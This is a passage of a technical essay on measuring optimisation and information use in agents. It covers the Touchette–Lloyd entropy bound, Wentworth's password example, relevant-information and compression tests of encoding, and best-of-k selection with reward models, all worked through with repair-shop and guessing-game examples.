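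$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A).$$

The term $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can produce under the same dynamics, starting from any distribution of states. It depends on the environment and the available actions, not on the system under test. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond it requires at least one bit of information about the state.

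The proof is short. Take only the occasions on which the system chose one particular action $a$. The states on those occasions have the distribution $P(X\mid A=a)$. A blind policy that always chose $a$ would get exactly the same results from states with that distribution, so the fall in entropy cannot exceed the blind maximum:

$$H(X\mid A=a) - H(Y\mid A=a) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}.$$

This holds for every action, so it also holds on average, which gives $H(X\mid A) - H(Y\mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$. Adding $I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X\mid A)$ to both sides gives

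$$H(X) - H(Y\mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A).$$

Finally, knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the result, so $H(Y)$ is at least $H(Y\mid A)$. Replacing $H(Y\mid A)$ with $H(Y)$ therefore cannot increase the left side, and the theorem follows. In effect, a sighted policy uses the observation to choose from a set of blind policies.

The theorem uses $I(X;A)$, the information the action contains about the state, which can be less than the sensor receives. For example, a repairer who sees a warning light and ignores it has $I(X;A) = 0$. The action can't contain more information about the state than the observations supplied, so any minimum for the information in the action also applies to the sensor.

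### A guessing game with five-bit strings

Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

With no information, she should enter anything except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, because the computer may have picked either 00000 or 11111. Each of the other 30 possible outputs has probability 1/32, so the entropy is 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5. If she sees the first bit, she can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which doubles her chance of a match and lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Seeing two bits lowers it to 4.64 bits.

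| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The blind maximum for this game is 1 bit. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player reaches this maximum by always entering 11111, because the output is then always 00000. Any fall of more than 1 bit therefore proves that the player has information about the string.

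*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, considers an onlooker who knows only that the output entropy was 2.83 bits. Entropy fell by 2.17 bits, so the player must have used at least 1.17 bits of information, though she actually used 4. For the player who sees three bits, entropy falls by less than 1 bit, so the onlooker cannot conclude that the player used any information.

An onlooker who also knows what the player enters can get a higher minimum by stopping the proof one step early, at $H(Y\mid A)$. Each entry leaves only two strings the computer might have picked, so the output entropy given the entry averages 0.94 bits. The minimum rises to $5 - 0.94 - 1 = 3.06$ bits. This is of limited use, because someone with records of both states and actions could usually estimate $I(X;A)$ directly. Changing the inputs is more useful. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player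 who sees four bits is always right. The entropy then falls from 4 bits to 0, and the onlooker can infer at least 3 bits from the outputs alone.

The answer is exact in a harsher game, where the computer outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random after a wrong entry. No blind policy can then reduce the entropy from any starting distribution, so the blind maximum is 0. With strings that end in 1, the player reduces the entropy by 4 bits, so she must have used at least 4 bits, which is the true figure. A good test of observation is therefore one where acting blindly achieves little.

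At the other extreme, the computer might output 00000 whatever anyone enters. The entropy would fall by 5 bits every time, but the blind maximum would also be 5, so the result would be no evidence about the player. Information also doesn't guarantee success. In the original game, a player could see all five bits and enter the string with every bit flipped. Her action would contain 5 bits of information about the state, but she would never match it and would do slightly worse than the best blind player.

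### A blind policy that chooses its own inputs

The theorem fails if the baseline is a blind player who faces the same strings as the sighted player, though that comparison would be more natural. The harsher game shows this. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings, neither of them 00000. A player who knows which one it picked reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player can enter only one of the two, and when she is wrong the output scatters over 31 strings. She raises the entropy by 2.48 bits, to 3.48.

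If the sighted player's 1 bit of information only added 1 bit to that baseline, she could at best limit the rise in entropy to 1.48 bits. She actually lowers entropy by 1 bit, so her single bit of observation improves the result by 3.48 bits compared with a blind player in the same position. The theorem still holds because it allows the blind policy to start from the distribution most favourable to it. Here, that is a string known in advance, for which the fall in entropy is 0.

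This generous baseline is also why expected utility can't simply replace entropy. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* offered a version of the result for utility, or for several timesteps, as a research project. Simply substituting utility gives a result that is true but useless. A blind repairer who may choose her inputs will choose a workshop where every machine has fault 1, and will always use repair 1. She never fails, so no sighted repairer can beat her and there is no advantage for the information term to measure. The same happens in any environment, because expected utility is an average over pairs of state and action, and at least one pair is as good as the average. Choosing a single starting state doesn't help with entropy, because a state that is already certain has no entropy to lose.

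Entropy is also a flawed measure of success, because it ignores how outcomes are ranked. Someone who reduces every machine to the same pile of scrap leaves no uncertainty about the result, so they would count as successful by this measure.

### How much one bit of observation can unlock

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a system can gain from one bit of observation. In his setup, the system receives a random goal $G$ and an observation $O$, and uses both to choose an action $A$. The outcome $Y$ depends on $A$ and $O$. He defines the amount of optimisation as the largest possible mutual information $I(G;Y)$ over all ways of choosing the action, which resembles channel capacity. If an onlooker can work out the goal from the outcome, the system must be able to steer the outcome to fit the goal. Wentworth takes $G$ to be a very long string of coin flips, so that the number of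 possible goals never limits the result.

In Wentworth's simplest example, the observation is a fair coin flip, the action is also one bit, and the outcome is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. A system that can't see the coin flip has an even chance of getting 0 or 1 whatever it does, which is zero bits of optimisation, while a system that can see it can choose the outcome, which is one bit. Wentworth conjectured that, in general, observing $n$ bits could add at most $n$ bits of optimisation.

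He then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a reader, Yair Halberstadt. In it, a link can carry a million-bit message, but only for someone who supplies a random 50-bit password. The action consists of a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message. If it is wrong, the outcome is 0. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability $2^{-50}$, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50 bits of the password raises its capacity to about a million bits.

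Most of that gain comes from the last few bits of the password, because each known bit doubles the chance of guessing the rest. With 30 bits known, the system has a capacity of only about 1 bit. With 49 known, it has a capacity of about half a million bits, and the last bit of the password adds another half a million.

Nobody in the discussion found a general upper limit. A limit of doubling per observed bit fits the password example but not the coin flip, where one bit takes the system from zero to one. One reader suggested that a system could always guess the observation and act as if the guess were right, keeping a share of its performance equal to the chance of being right. By that argument, the blind system in the coin example should keep half its performance, but it has no control at all. A wrong guess about the coin produces the opposite of the intended outcome, and an onlooker can't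 tell which outcomes to trust. By contrast, a wrong password produces a 0, which is recognisable as a failure.

Another suggestion was to count policies. With $m$ actions and $n$ possible observations, there are $m^n$ ways to assign an action to each observation, and picking one takes $n\log_2 m$ bits. One extra bit of observation doubles $n$, and so doubles the number of bits needed. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives the same expression, with $n$ as the number of states, for the information that an optimal policy conveys about its environment.

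One reader objected that the password example was a kind of cheat, because the world does not generally behave like a lock. Wentworth replied that a few bits of knowledge can often have large effects. Maxwell's equations make electronics possible, and knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process lets people make huge quantities of fertiliser and explosives. The reader answered that these are facts about laws, not about the current state. A chemist who knows the catalyst still has to know what is in each tank, and the amount of that information grows with the output.

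The distinction matters for measurement because $I(X;A)$ measures only information about the state. The player who reverses every bit has as much information about the string as one who copies it, but she does not understand the rules. *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about modelling the dynamics as still to be proved. Wentworth also thought that a limit might exist for the world as a whole, with locks giving extra power over only one part of it, but he did not see how to make such a limit informative.

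His definition does have a practical use for systems that accept many different goals. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) studies agents trained to reach whichever state someone commands, and likewise treats the commanded goal as a message and the state reached as what the receiver gets. This makes it possible to get a minimum from a success rate. If there are $N$ possible goals and the agent reaches the commanded one with probability $J$, the outcome carries at least

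$$H(G) - h(J) - (1-J)\log_2(N-1)$$

bits about the goal, where $h(J)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $J$. For eight equally likely goals and a success rate of one half, this comes to $3 - 1 - 1.40 = 0.60$ bits. That is also the half-successful repairer's least-disturbance score, and the match is not a coincidence: for equally likely goals the expression equals the KL divergence of a success rate of $J$ from one of $1/N$.

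### Three answers for one password

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is consistent with Wentworth's example because the two use different definitions of optimisation. The theorem seems to allow only 50 bits of optimisation from 50 bits of information, while Wentworth's example gets a million. Wentworth counts the outcomes that a system could bring about on demand, whereas Touchette and Lloyd use the fall in entropy, which measures how predictable one policy makes the outcome. Suppose the owner of the password always sends the same message. The outcome is almost certainly 0 without the password and certainly the message with it, so the password hardly changes the entropy, even though it gives the owner a choice among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ messages.

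A redesigned lock can make the password affect entropy. Suppose a vault holds a million random bits, and entering the right password erases them. The state consists of these bits and a 50-bit password, 1,000,050 bits in all. Someone who knows the password removes a million bits of entropy, while someone guessing blindly at the same vault removes almost none. But the theorem lets the blind policy choose its inputs, so it can start with a vault whose password is always the same and also erase a million bits. The theorem then allows a fall of up to 1,000,050 bits. The actual fall is within this limit, but the limit does not show how much knowing the password matters.

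The least-disturbance measure gives a third answer. It scores a result by the smallest KL divergence from the default among distributions that do equally well. Suppose the goal is to deliver one particular message, and by default the system sends it with a random password. The message arrives with probability $2^{-50}$ by default and with certainty when the password is known, so the score is 50 bits, whatever the message's length.

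That score equals the information observed, and under a suitable default it can never exceed it. To construct the default, let the system respond each time to observations from some other occasion. It takes each action as often as before, but the actions no longer have anything to do with the current state. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the real pairing of states with actions and this shuffled one. The dynamics then turn both pairings into outcomes, and passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. If $P$ is the real distribution of outcomes and $Q$ the shuffled one,

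$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \le I(X;A).$$

This argument can also be run as an experiment. A workshop manager could give each repairer the job card from a different machine and see how far the success rate drops. Shuffling the cards doesn't change the repairers' habits or the mix of repairs they attempt, so the drop measures what the cards contribute. Shuffling is also a check on direct estimates of mutual information, which come out too high in small samples. With eight faults, eight repairs and 200 trials, an estimate from raw frequencies would average nearly 0.2 bits even if the repairer chose at random.

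### Three warning lights

The repair example shows this on a small scale. Suppose the machine has three warning lights, and each halves the number of possible faults. The repairer tries the repair for one of the faults that are still possible. If she is wrong, the machine stays broken.

| Lights seen | Success rate | Fall in entropy | Least-disturbance score | Control over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
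| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The entropy starts at 3 bits, the uncertainty about the fault. As long as only broken machines arrive, a fixed repair turns one fault into a running machine and leaves the other seven unchanged. It never turns two different states into the same one, so a blind repairer removes no uncertainty and the blind maximum is 0. The proof of the theorem needs only starting distributions over states that actually occur. The fall in entropy therefore can't exceed the number of lights seen.

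The last column applies Wentworth's definition. It assumes that the owner orders the repairer either to fix the machine or to leave it broken, and that the repairer can always leave it broken by doing nothing. Each figure is the most information that the result can carry about the order. It can't exceed 1 bit because there are only two outcomes.

Her least-disturbance score never exceeds the number of bits observed either, consistent with the shuffling argument. But the first light adds only 0.08 to the score, while the second adds 0.51 and the third 2.40. A limit on the total doesn't limit what one more bit can add, because information that was of little use earlier can become useful once the rest arrives.

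The lights are interchangeable, so the 2.40 bits are credited to whichever one is added last. Covering one light at a time makes each appear to be worth 2.40 bits, or 7.2 for all three, although the total score is only 3. Testing each light alone gives scores that add up to only 0.25 bits. A score for one sensor therefore means little unless the tester also reports which other sensors were working.

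### Moving towards a goal

In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a theorem of the same kind that takes the goal into account. The goal is a distribution $g$ over outcomes. It can put all its probability on one outcome, such as a running machine, or spread it over several. For example, a poker player may want to raise, call and fold in certain proportions, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. The loss of a policy $\pi$ is the KL divergence $L(\pi) = D(g\,\|\,P_\pi)$, where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of outcomes the policy produces. When $g$ puts all its probability on success, the loss is $-\log_2$ of the success rate.

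Let $L_{\text{blind}}$ be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve with the same distribution of states. This is the natural baseline that the Touchette–Lloyd theorem could not use. The new theorem puts a limit on how far a policy can improve on it:

$$L_{\text{blind}} - L(\pi) \;\le\; I(X;A) + \text{correction}.$$

With natural logarithms, so that everything is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the correction can take the form

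$$2\sqrt{L(\pi)\,I(X;A)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{L(\pi)}{2}}\;\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state. The correction shrinks with the square root of the loss. For a policy that meets its goal exactly it is zero, and then $I(X;A) \ge L_{\text{blind}}$.

The proof compares the policy with its shuffled version. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the real and shuffled outcomes, as before. The shuffled policy is blind, so its loss is at least $L_{\text{blind}}$. The difference between the two losses is

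$$\sum_y g(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = D(P\,\|\,Q) + \sum_y \big(g(y)-P(y)\big)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The shuffling argument shows that $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is at most $I(X;A)$. The remaining sum exists only because the policy misses its goal, and it is small when $P$ is close to $g$. Its size comes partly from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. A sharper variant of the theorem still contains a correction, so Pinsker's inequality is not the only cause. The baseline can also observe something. If it is a repairer with one warning light, the theorem concerns the information used beyond that light.

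Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each day a person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and she succeeds only if she goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it is dry. A blind policy succeeds at most half the time, so $L_{\text{blind}}$ is 1 bit. If she succeeds on 99% of days, the inequality guarantees that her choices contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no positive lower bound here, because a blind policy can remove more entropy than she does. Staying at home every day makes failure certain, which removes the whole 1 bit of entropy, whereas she removes only 0.92 bits.

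In this case we can avoid the correction by taking the goal to be the result she actually achieves, 99% success and 1% failure. Her loss is then zero. The best blind policy has a loss of 0.92 bits against that goal, so she must have used at least 0.92 bits.

Consistent failure distorts the older bound even more when there are several faults. The 2026 proof includes an example of a service with six fault modes and five possible actions, at least one of which clears each fault. For simplicity, suppose the faults are equally likely, action 1 clears faults 1 and 2, and each of the other actions clears one of the remaining four. The best blind policy always takes action 1 and succeeds 1 time in 3. An operator who always restores the service must therefore use at least $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information about the fault.

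The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a much lower figure. If the outcome is whether the service is up or down, the operator reduces the entropy from 2.58 bits to 0. Now suppose a blind policy always takes action 5, and the starting fault is one of the five that action 5 does not clear. The service stays down every time, so the entropy falls from $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits to 0. Subtracting this reduction from the operator's shows that she uses at least 0.26 bits of information. She actually uses 2.25 bits, so even the better bound is below the true amount.

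The new baseline is also easier to calculate. The Touchette–Lloyd baseline requires a search over every possible starting distribution. For $L_{\text{blind}}$, one can start by giving all actions equal probability and then repeatedly apply

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \pi_t(a)\sum_y g(y)\,\frac{P(y\mid a)}{P_t(y)},$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of outcomes under the current probabilities $\pi_t$. In the service example, choosing uniformly succeeds 1 time in 5. Action 1 succeeds 1 time in 3, which is 5/3 of that average, so its probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The success rate then goes from 1/5 to 2/9, then to 1/4, and on towards 1/3. After $t$ rounds, the calculated loss exceeds the true minimum by at most $\log_2 5 / t$ bits, or the logarithm of the number of actions divided by $t$ in general. The method requires that some action can produce each outcome the goal calls for.

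Anyone who uses it must still know how often each state occurs and what each action does. This is realistic for a designed test but less so for a system in real use. Both theorems also cover a single step, with the information available at the moment of acting. *Proof Explained* leaves open what happens when a policy must remember earlier states to choose well, as a repairer must if the warning light went out before she picked up her tools.

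## Measuring encoding

A repairer who reads the warning lights and then walks to the tool store can act only on what she remembers or has written on the job card. We can measure how much information the card holds about the state $X$, which is the mutual information $I(X;M)$ between $X$ and the stored variable $M$, and how much of that information the goal requires.

### Relevant information

The standard measure of what a goal requires is relevant information, which van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, define as the least mutual information between state and action that permits a given performance $v$:

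$$I_{\text{rel}}(v) = \min_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\,\ge\,v} I(X;A).$$

The minimum runs over all policies $\pi$, so it depends on the task and the environment, not on any particular agent. For example, an animal crossing a forest has to register where the trees are, but not their colour. As with the sensor, a minimum for the information in the action is also a minimum for the encoding.

The minimisation has the same form as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that asks how few bits a message needs if the receiver can tolerate some errors. The state corresponds to the message, the policy to the channel and a poor action to an error. The best policies have the form

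$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto p(a)\,e^{\beta u(x,a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ overall. At $\beta = 0$ the action ignores the state, and as $\beta$ grows the policy settles on the best action for each state. To find the policy for a given $\beta$, one guesses $p(a)$, calculates $\pi$, works out the new $p(a)$ and repeats until nothing changes. Running through all values of $\beta$ gives a curve of the best performance possible with each number of bits.

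Because of the factor $p(a)$, a policy with little information favours its most frequent actions. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, looked for this in 200 people who had to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Their choices were biased towards the keys they pressed most often. Time pressure strengthened this bias and made their choices depend less on the image.

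### The least information for half success

Take the eight equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and a repairer with success rate $J$. Suppose an onlooker knows which repair she tried and wants to know the fault. The onlooker needs to learn whether the repair was right, which takes $h(J)$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If it was wrong, seven faults remain, and picking one out takes at most $\log_2 7$ bits. Subtracting this uncertainty from the original 3 bits gives

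$$I(X;A) \ge 3 - h(J) - (1-J)\log_2 7.$$

The right-hand side is the same expression as for commanded goals, so succeeding half the time again requires at least 0.60 bits. A repairer reaches this limit if she picks the right repair half the time and otherwise picks each of the seven wrong ones equally often. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, her policy has $\beta = \ln 7$, which is also her optimising power $k$ on the Boltzmann scale.

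A few lines of algebra show why this expression equals her least-disturbance score:

$$\begin{aligned}
D(P\,\|\,Q) &= J\log_2\frac{J}{1/8} + (1-J)\log_2\frac{1-J}{7/8}\\
&= J\,(\log_2 J + 3) + (1-J)\big(\log_2(1-J) + 3 - \log_2 7\big)\\
&= 3 - h(J) - (1-J)\log_2 7.
\end{aligned}$$

The two 3s combine because $J$ and $1-J$ add up to 1, and the terms in $\log_2 J$ and $\log_2(1-J)$ make up $-h(J)$.

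The equality depends on the symmetry of the example. If fault 1 causes half of all breakdowns, a repairer who always tries repair 1 succeeds half the time with no information about the machine in front of her. Her least-disturbance score against random repair is still 0.60 bits, which comes from the workshop's records of how common each fault is.

### A repairer whose actions carry two bits

Now suppose two warning lights sort the faults into four pairs, and the repairer always tries the repair for the first fault in the pair. She also succeeds half the time, but her choice always reveals which pair the fault is in. Her actions therefore carry 2 bits of information about the fault, 1.40 more than the minimum.

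Part of the excess arises because the repairer uses only four of the eight repairs. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, calculate the effect of such a restriction by deleting the unused actions and recalculating the curve. With four repairs, succeeding half the time requires 1 bit, because she has to recognise the four faults she can fix but can choose a repair at random for the rest.

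| How she succeeds half the time | Bits about the fault in her actions |
|---|---|
| All eight repairs, errors spread evenly | 0.60 |
| Four repairs, always right for their own faults and random for the others | 1 |
| Two lights, one repair for each pair | 2 |
| Four faults always right, the other four always swapped among themselves | 3 |

The remaining bit comes from the lights. They look the same for both faults in a pair, so she can succeed half the time only by using everything they show. With those lights, any card holding less than 2 bits would lower her success rate, so the excess isn't evidence that her memory is wasteful.

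The figure of 0.60 is also a long-run average that no card for a single machine can achieve. A card with $m$ possible marks allows a success rate of at most $m/8$, so a 50% success rate takes four marks, or 2 bits. Encoding several machines together takes fewer bits per machine. For two machines, six marks are enough if mark $k$ means "try repair $k$ on both" and the writer picks a $k$ that matches at least one fault whenever she can. This gives a 52% success rate with 1.29 bits per machine.

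With larger batches, the figure falls towards 0.60. Marzen (2024) notes in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states* that mutual information gives the exact limit only for infinitely long batches, and that the limit for short ones is very difficult to calculate. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, expect the long-run figure to apply either when a task restarts repeatedly or when many separate decisions share one pool of processing capacity.

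The extra information may also help with a different goal. If the workshop allows a second attempt, the repairer with two lights always succeeds by the second, because only one fault in the pair is left. A repairer who follows the 0.60-bit policy and remembers only which repair she tried still has seven candidates, and her success rate after two attempts is just 57%.

The excess does show that a success rate reveals little about an encoding. A repairer can have full information about the fault and still succeed only half the time, as in the table's last row.

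### Memory and belief states

So far we have considered each decision separately. When an agent acts repeatedly, its earlier observations and actions contain information about the present, so it can take in less at each step. In *Hierarchical Behaviours*, Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv calculated this reduction for an agent crossing a grid to reach a goal. Without memory, the best route required 1.27 bits per step. Remembering the previous action reduced the average over two steps to 1.2 bits, but the first step then took 1.32. Splitting the decision between two layers raised the total to 1.81 bits, but the busier layer handled only 0.98. Adding memory or a second layer can therefore appear to increase or decrease the information required, depending on whether one measures the average, the peak or the total.

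These calculations treat the distribution of states as fixed, usually with all states equally likely. Van Dijk and Polani point out that an agent can change that distribution, for instance by following a well-trodden path instead of cutting through dense forest. The minimum calculated for a fixed distribution may then be more information than the agent needs. They propose adding the information the agent will need later to what it needs now.

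If no single observation reveals the state, the agent has to decide what to keep from its history. A natural summary is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. Researchers have found belief states represented in trained transformers. Marzen groups together all histories that lead to the same belief and proves that replacing a history with its group loses no reward and never requires more bits. Suppose three warning lights each show on or off once, in random order. Recording which of the 48 possible histories occurred takes 5.58 bits, but the order gives no information about the fault, so recording the belief takes only 3 bits.

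Marzen then plots the best possible reward against two separate rates, at which information passes from history to memory and from memory to action. Separating the rates distinguishes a card that is too small from a repairer who makes little use of it. Still (2009), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, had earlier penalised the complexity of the internal state and of the action separately, but with prediction as the goal. By that standard, a good memory keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, even if it has no bearing on a repair.

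A belief state can also contain more than the task requires. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) fixes a robot's sensors and motors and examines how simple its internal system can be. Such a system has a set of internal states, a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the new observation, and a policy that assigns an action to each state. It is minimally sufficient if it can do the task but any further reduction would make the task impossible. The paper proves that minimal systems exist and that, under some general conditions, there is only one, apart from equivalent versions. The basic definitions require no probabilities, so one can compare systems by what they distinguish without calculating bits.

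For example, suppose ten lights each show on or off in turn, at random. One repair works if the number of lights that came on is even, and another works if it is odd. The belief about the whole pattern takes 10 bits, but the repairer needs only a single mark that she flips whenever a light comes on. After five lights, this mark contains no information about which repair will work, because the other five could still make either one right. But if someone erases it, her success rate falls from 100% to 50%. A memory can therefore be essential before it has any mutual information with the right action. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* describes something similar in sensors, called concomitant information, which is the extra information an agent must have to access the relevant part.

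### One encoding for several tasks

Suppose each fault determines both which toolbox the repairer needs, red or blue, and which shelf the storekeeper has to restock, left or right. The four combinations are equally likely, and the job card has one box to tick. If a tick means "red", the repairer is always right and the storekeeper is right half the time. If a tick means "red and left", each can be right 75% of the time. The average is 75% either way. But if 70% of enquiries come from the repairer, answers are right 85% of the time under the first scheme and still 75% under the second.

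In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues studied this kind of conflict with an agent at the centre of a three-by-three grid. On each trial the goal appeared in one of two known cells, and the agent's representation of its situation could hold only a limited number of bits. Low capacity led the agent to specialise only when one goal was easier to exploit, because it was either closer or more frequent. When the goals were equally attainable, the agent divided its moves between them. The loss favours such hedging because it is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the optimal one, which becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the optimal policy would take.

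A task that needs fewer bits can still lose more performance when capacity falls short. With goals at opposite edges, 1 bit was almost enough, since the agent mainly had to know whether to go up or down, but below 1 bit its performance collapsed. Goals in adjacent corners needed more information for perfect performance, yet a low-capacity agent did better on them because the two routes shared some moves. A single test at full capacity wouldn't reveal this difference, so the tester should vary the capacity for each task separately.

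### The compression test

For an existing system, the question is how much of what it holds it actually uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, provide a general test. They scramble part of the information a system has about its environment, let events run on and see how well the system keeps itself in existence. A bird that has hidden food will do worse, for instance, if someone moves it to a random forest where its memory of the hiding places is useless. With a success rate in place of survival, the procedure is as follows:

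1. Choose the internal variable, such as the job card, and estimate its mutual information with the state.
2. Compress or corrupt the variable by increasing amounts and leave everything else alone.
3. At each level, record the bits that remain and the system's performance.
4. Plot performance against bits, and find the fewest bits at which performance is still as good as before.

In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and knows exactly which one contains food, which takes 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from a neighbouring cell, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle cells. Merging them reduces the information to 1.37 bits without changing the agent's chance of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio 1.37/2.32, about 0.6, the system's semantic efficiency.

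In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the test to a simulated forager by adding noise to its sense of direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, then fell steeply. The threshold depends only on geometry. If the forager detects food at twice the distance from which it can collect it, an error of up to 30 degrees either way still brings the food within reach. It therefore needs $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits per detection, and further precision adds almost nothing to its expected lifetime.

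The plot shows two quantities. The point where the flat part ends is an amount of information, in bits. The total fall in performance once all the bits are gone is the value of that information, in the unit used to measure performance. Tishby and Polani warn against confusing the two. The half-successful repairer gains $300 per machine from the 2 bits her lights provide, but the same 2 bits would be worth ten times as much if a running machine were worth $8,000 instead of $800.

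The result also depends on how the tester damages the variable. Suppose the card gives the exact fault, and the repairer follows it. If the tester replaces the entry with a random one 4 times in 7, the repairer's success rate falls to one half and the card retains 0.60 bits, the theoretical minimum. If the tester instead merges faults into groups and writes a random fault from the right group on the card, a success rate of one half requires at least 1.55 bits. Both figures are correct, but curves are comparable only if they were made with the same kind of damage.

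Damage can also cause failure for reasons unrelated to the lost information. A blank card may confuse a repairer who has never seen one, even if she didn't need what was on it. Swapping entries between jobs avoids this because every card still looks normal. Alternatively, the tester can let the system retrain on the compressed variable, which shows what information is enough for the task but no longer shows what the original system was using.

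### Biased estimates and unused information

Mutual information estimates are biased upward in small samples, and the bias grows quickly with the number of values the variable can take. Suppose a card has ten boxes that someone ticks at random, without looking at the machine. After 200 jobs, almost every card is different, so each pattern of ticks appears to identify one fault. The estimate is about 2.8 bits out of a possible 3, although the true figure is zero. A neural network's internal state may have thousands of dimensions, which makes the problem far worse.

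Sowinski and colleagues considered only the nearest piece of food and the forager's direction, rather than estimate the full joint distribution of agent and environment, which they say may be intractable for realistic systems. Another way to measure encoding is to train a program on some of the cards to guess the fault, then test it on the rest. If it is right with probability $J$ on new cards, the formula for the half-successful repairer gives a minimum for the information the cards hold, apart from sampling error in $J$. The true amount may be higher because the program may miss some of the information.

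Even a perfect estimate of $I(X;M)$ includes information that the system never uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine an agent with 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Measured by mutual information alone, its encoding would seem about a thousand times richer than that of an agent with only the useful bit. The compression test removes the 1,000 bits without any loss.

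A flat curve does not prove that the information is useless, because the system may hold a second copy. The tester therefore has to damage both copies together. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) proposes watching for any change in the system's later behaviour, not just in its survival, which would also reveal information that serves a purpose the tester hadn't thought of.

Performance may even rise when a system loses information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. It encodes that direction as accurately as a normal bacterium does, but scrambling the information would help it survive.

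## Measuring evaluation and planning

The bacterium that swims away from food has the right information but fails at evaluation, because it ranks its options the wrong way round. Evaluation and planning depend on each other so closely that it makes sense to measure them together.

Suppose a repairer knows a machine's fault and must find the matching repair among the eight. She succeeds 1 time in 8 if she thinks of all eight repairs but scores them at random, or if she scores perfectly but thinks of only one repair, picked at random. She always succeeds if she thinks of all eight and scores them perfectly. If she starts with one random repair and random scoring, improving only one of the two skills leaves her success rate at 1 in 8.

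A tester can measure evaluation and planning separately by holding one fixed and varying the other. To measure planning, the tester keeps the same scorer and varies the number of candidates. To measure evaluation, the tester records one pool of candidates and has different scorers choose from it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this division to a common technique for language models, in which one model writes several answers to a question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the answer with the highest score is selected. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ answers is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and a perfect scorer would always select a correct answer when there is one.

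With $p = 0.1$ and ten answers, a perfect scorer succeeds 65% of the time and a random one 10%. If the actual scorer reaches 40%, the 25-percentage-point gap from the perfect scorer is due to poor evaluation. Other components can be isolated in the same way. For example, the TasteVal tests of research judgement give every model the same coding agent.

### The best of k candidates

The simplest planner draws $k$ candidates at random from the default distribution, evaluates them correctly and keeps the best. To find its average score on Yudkowsky's measure, we assume the ranking is fine enough that ties don't matter, and let $T$ be the default probability of doing at least as well as a given candidate. For a random candidate, $T$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because one candidate in ten is in the top tenth and the same holds for any other fraction. The candidate's score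 is $-\ln T$ nats, which exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$.

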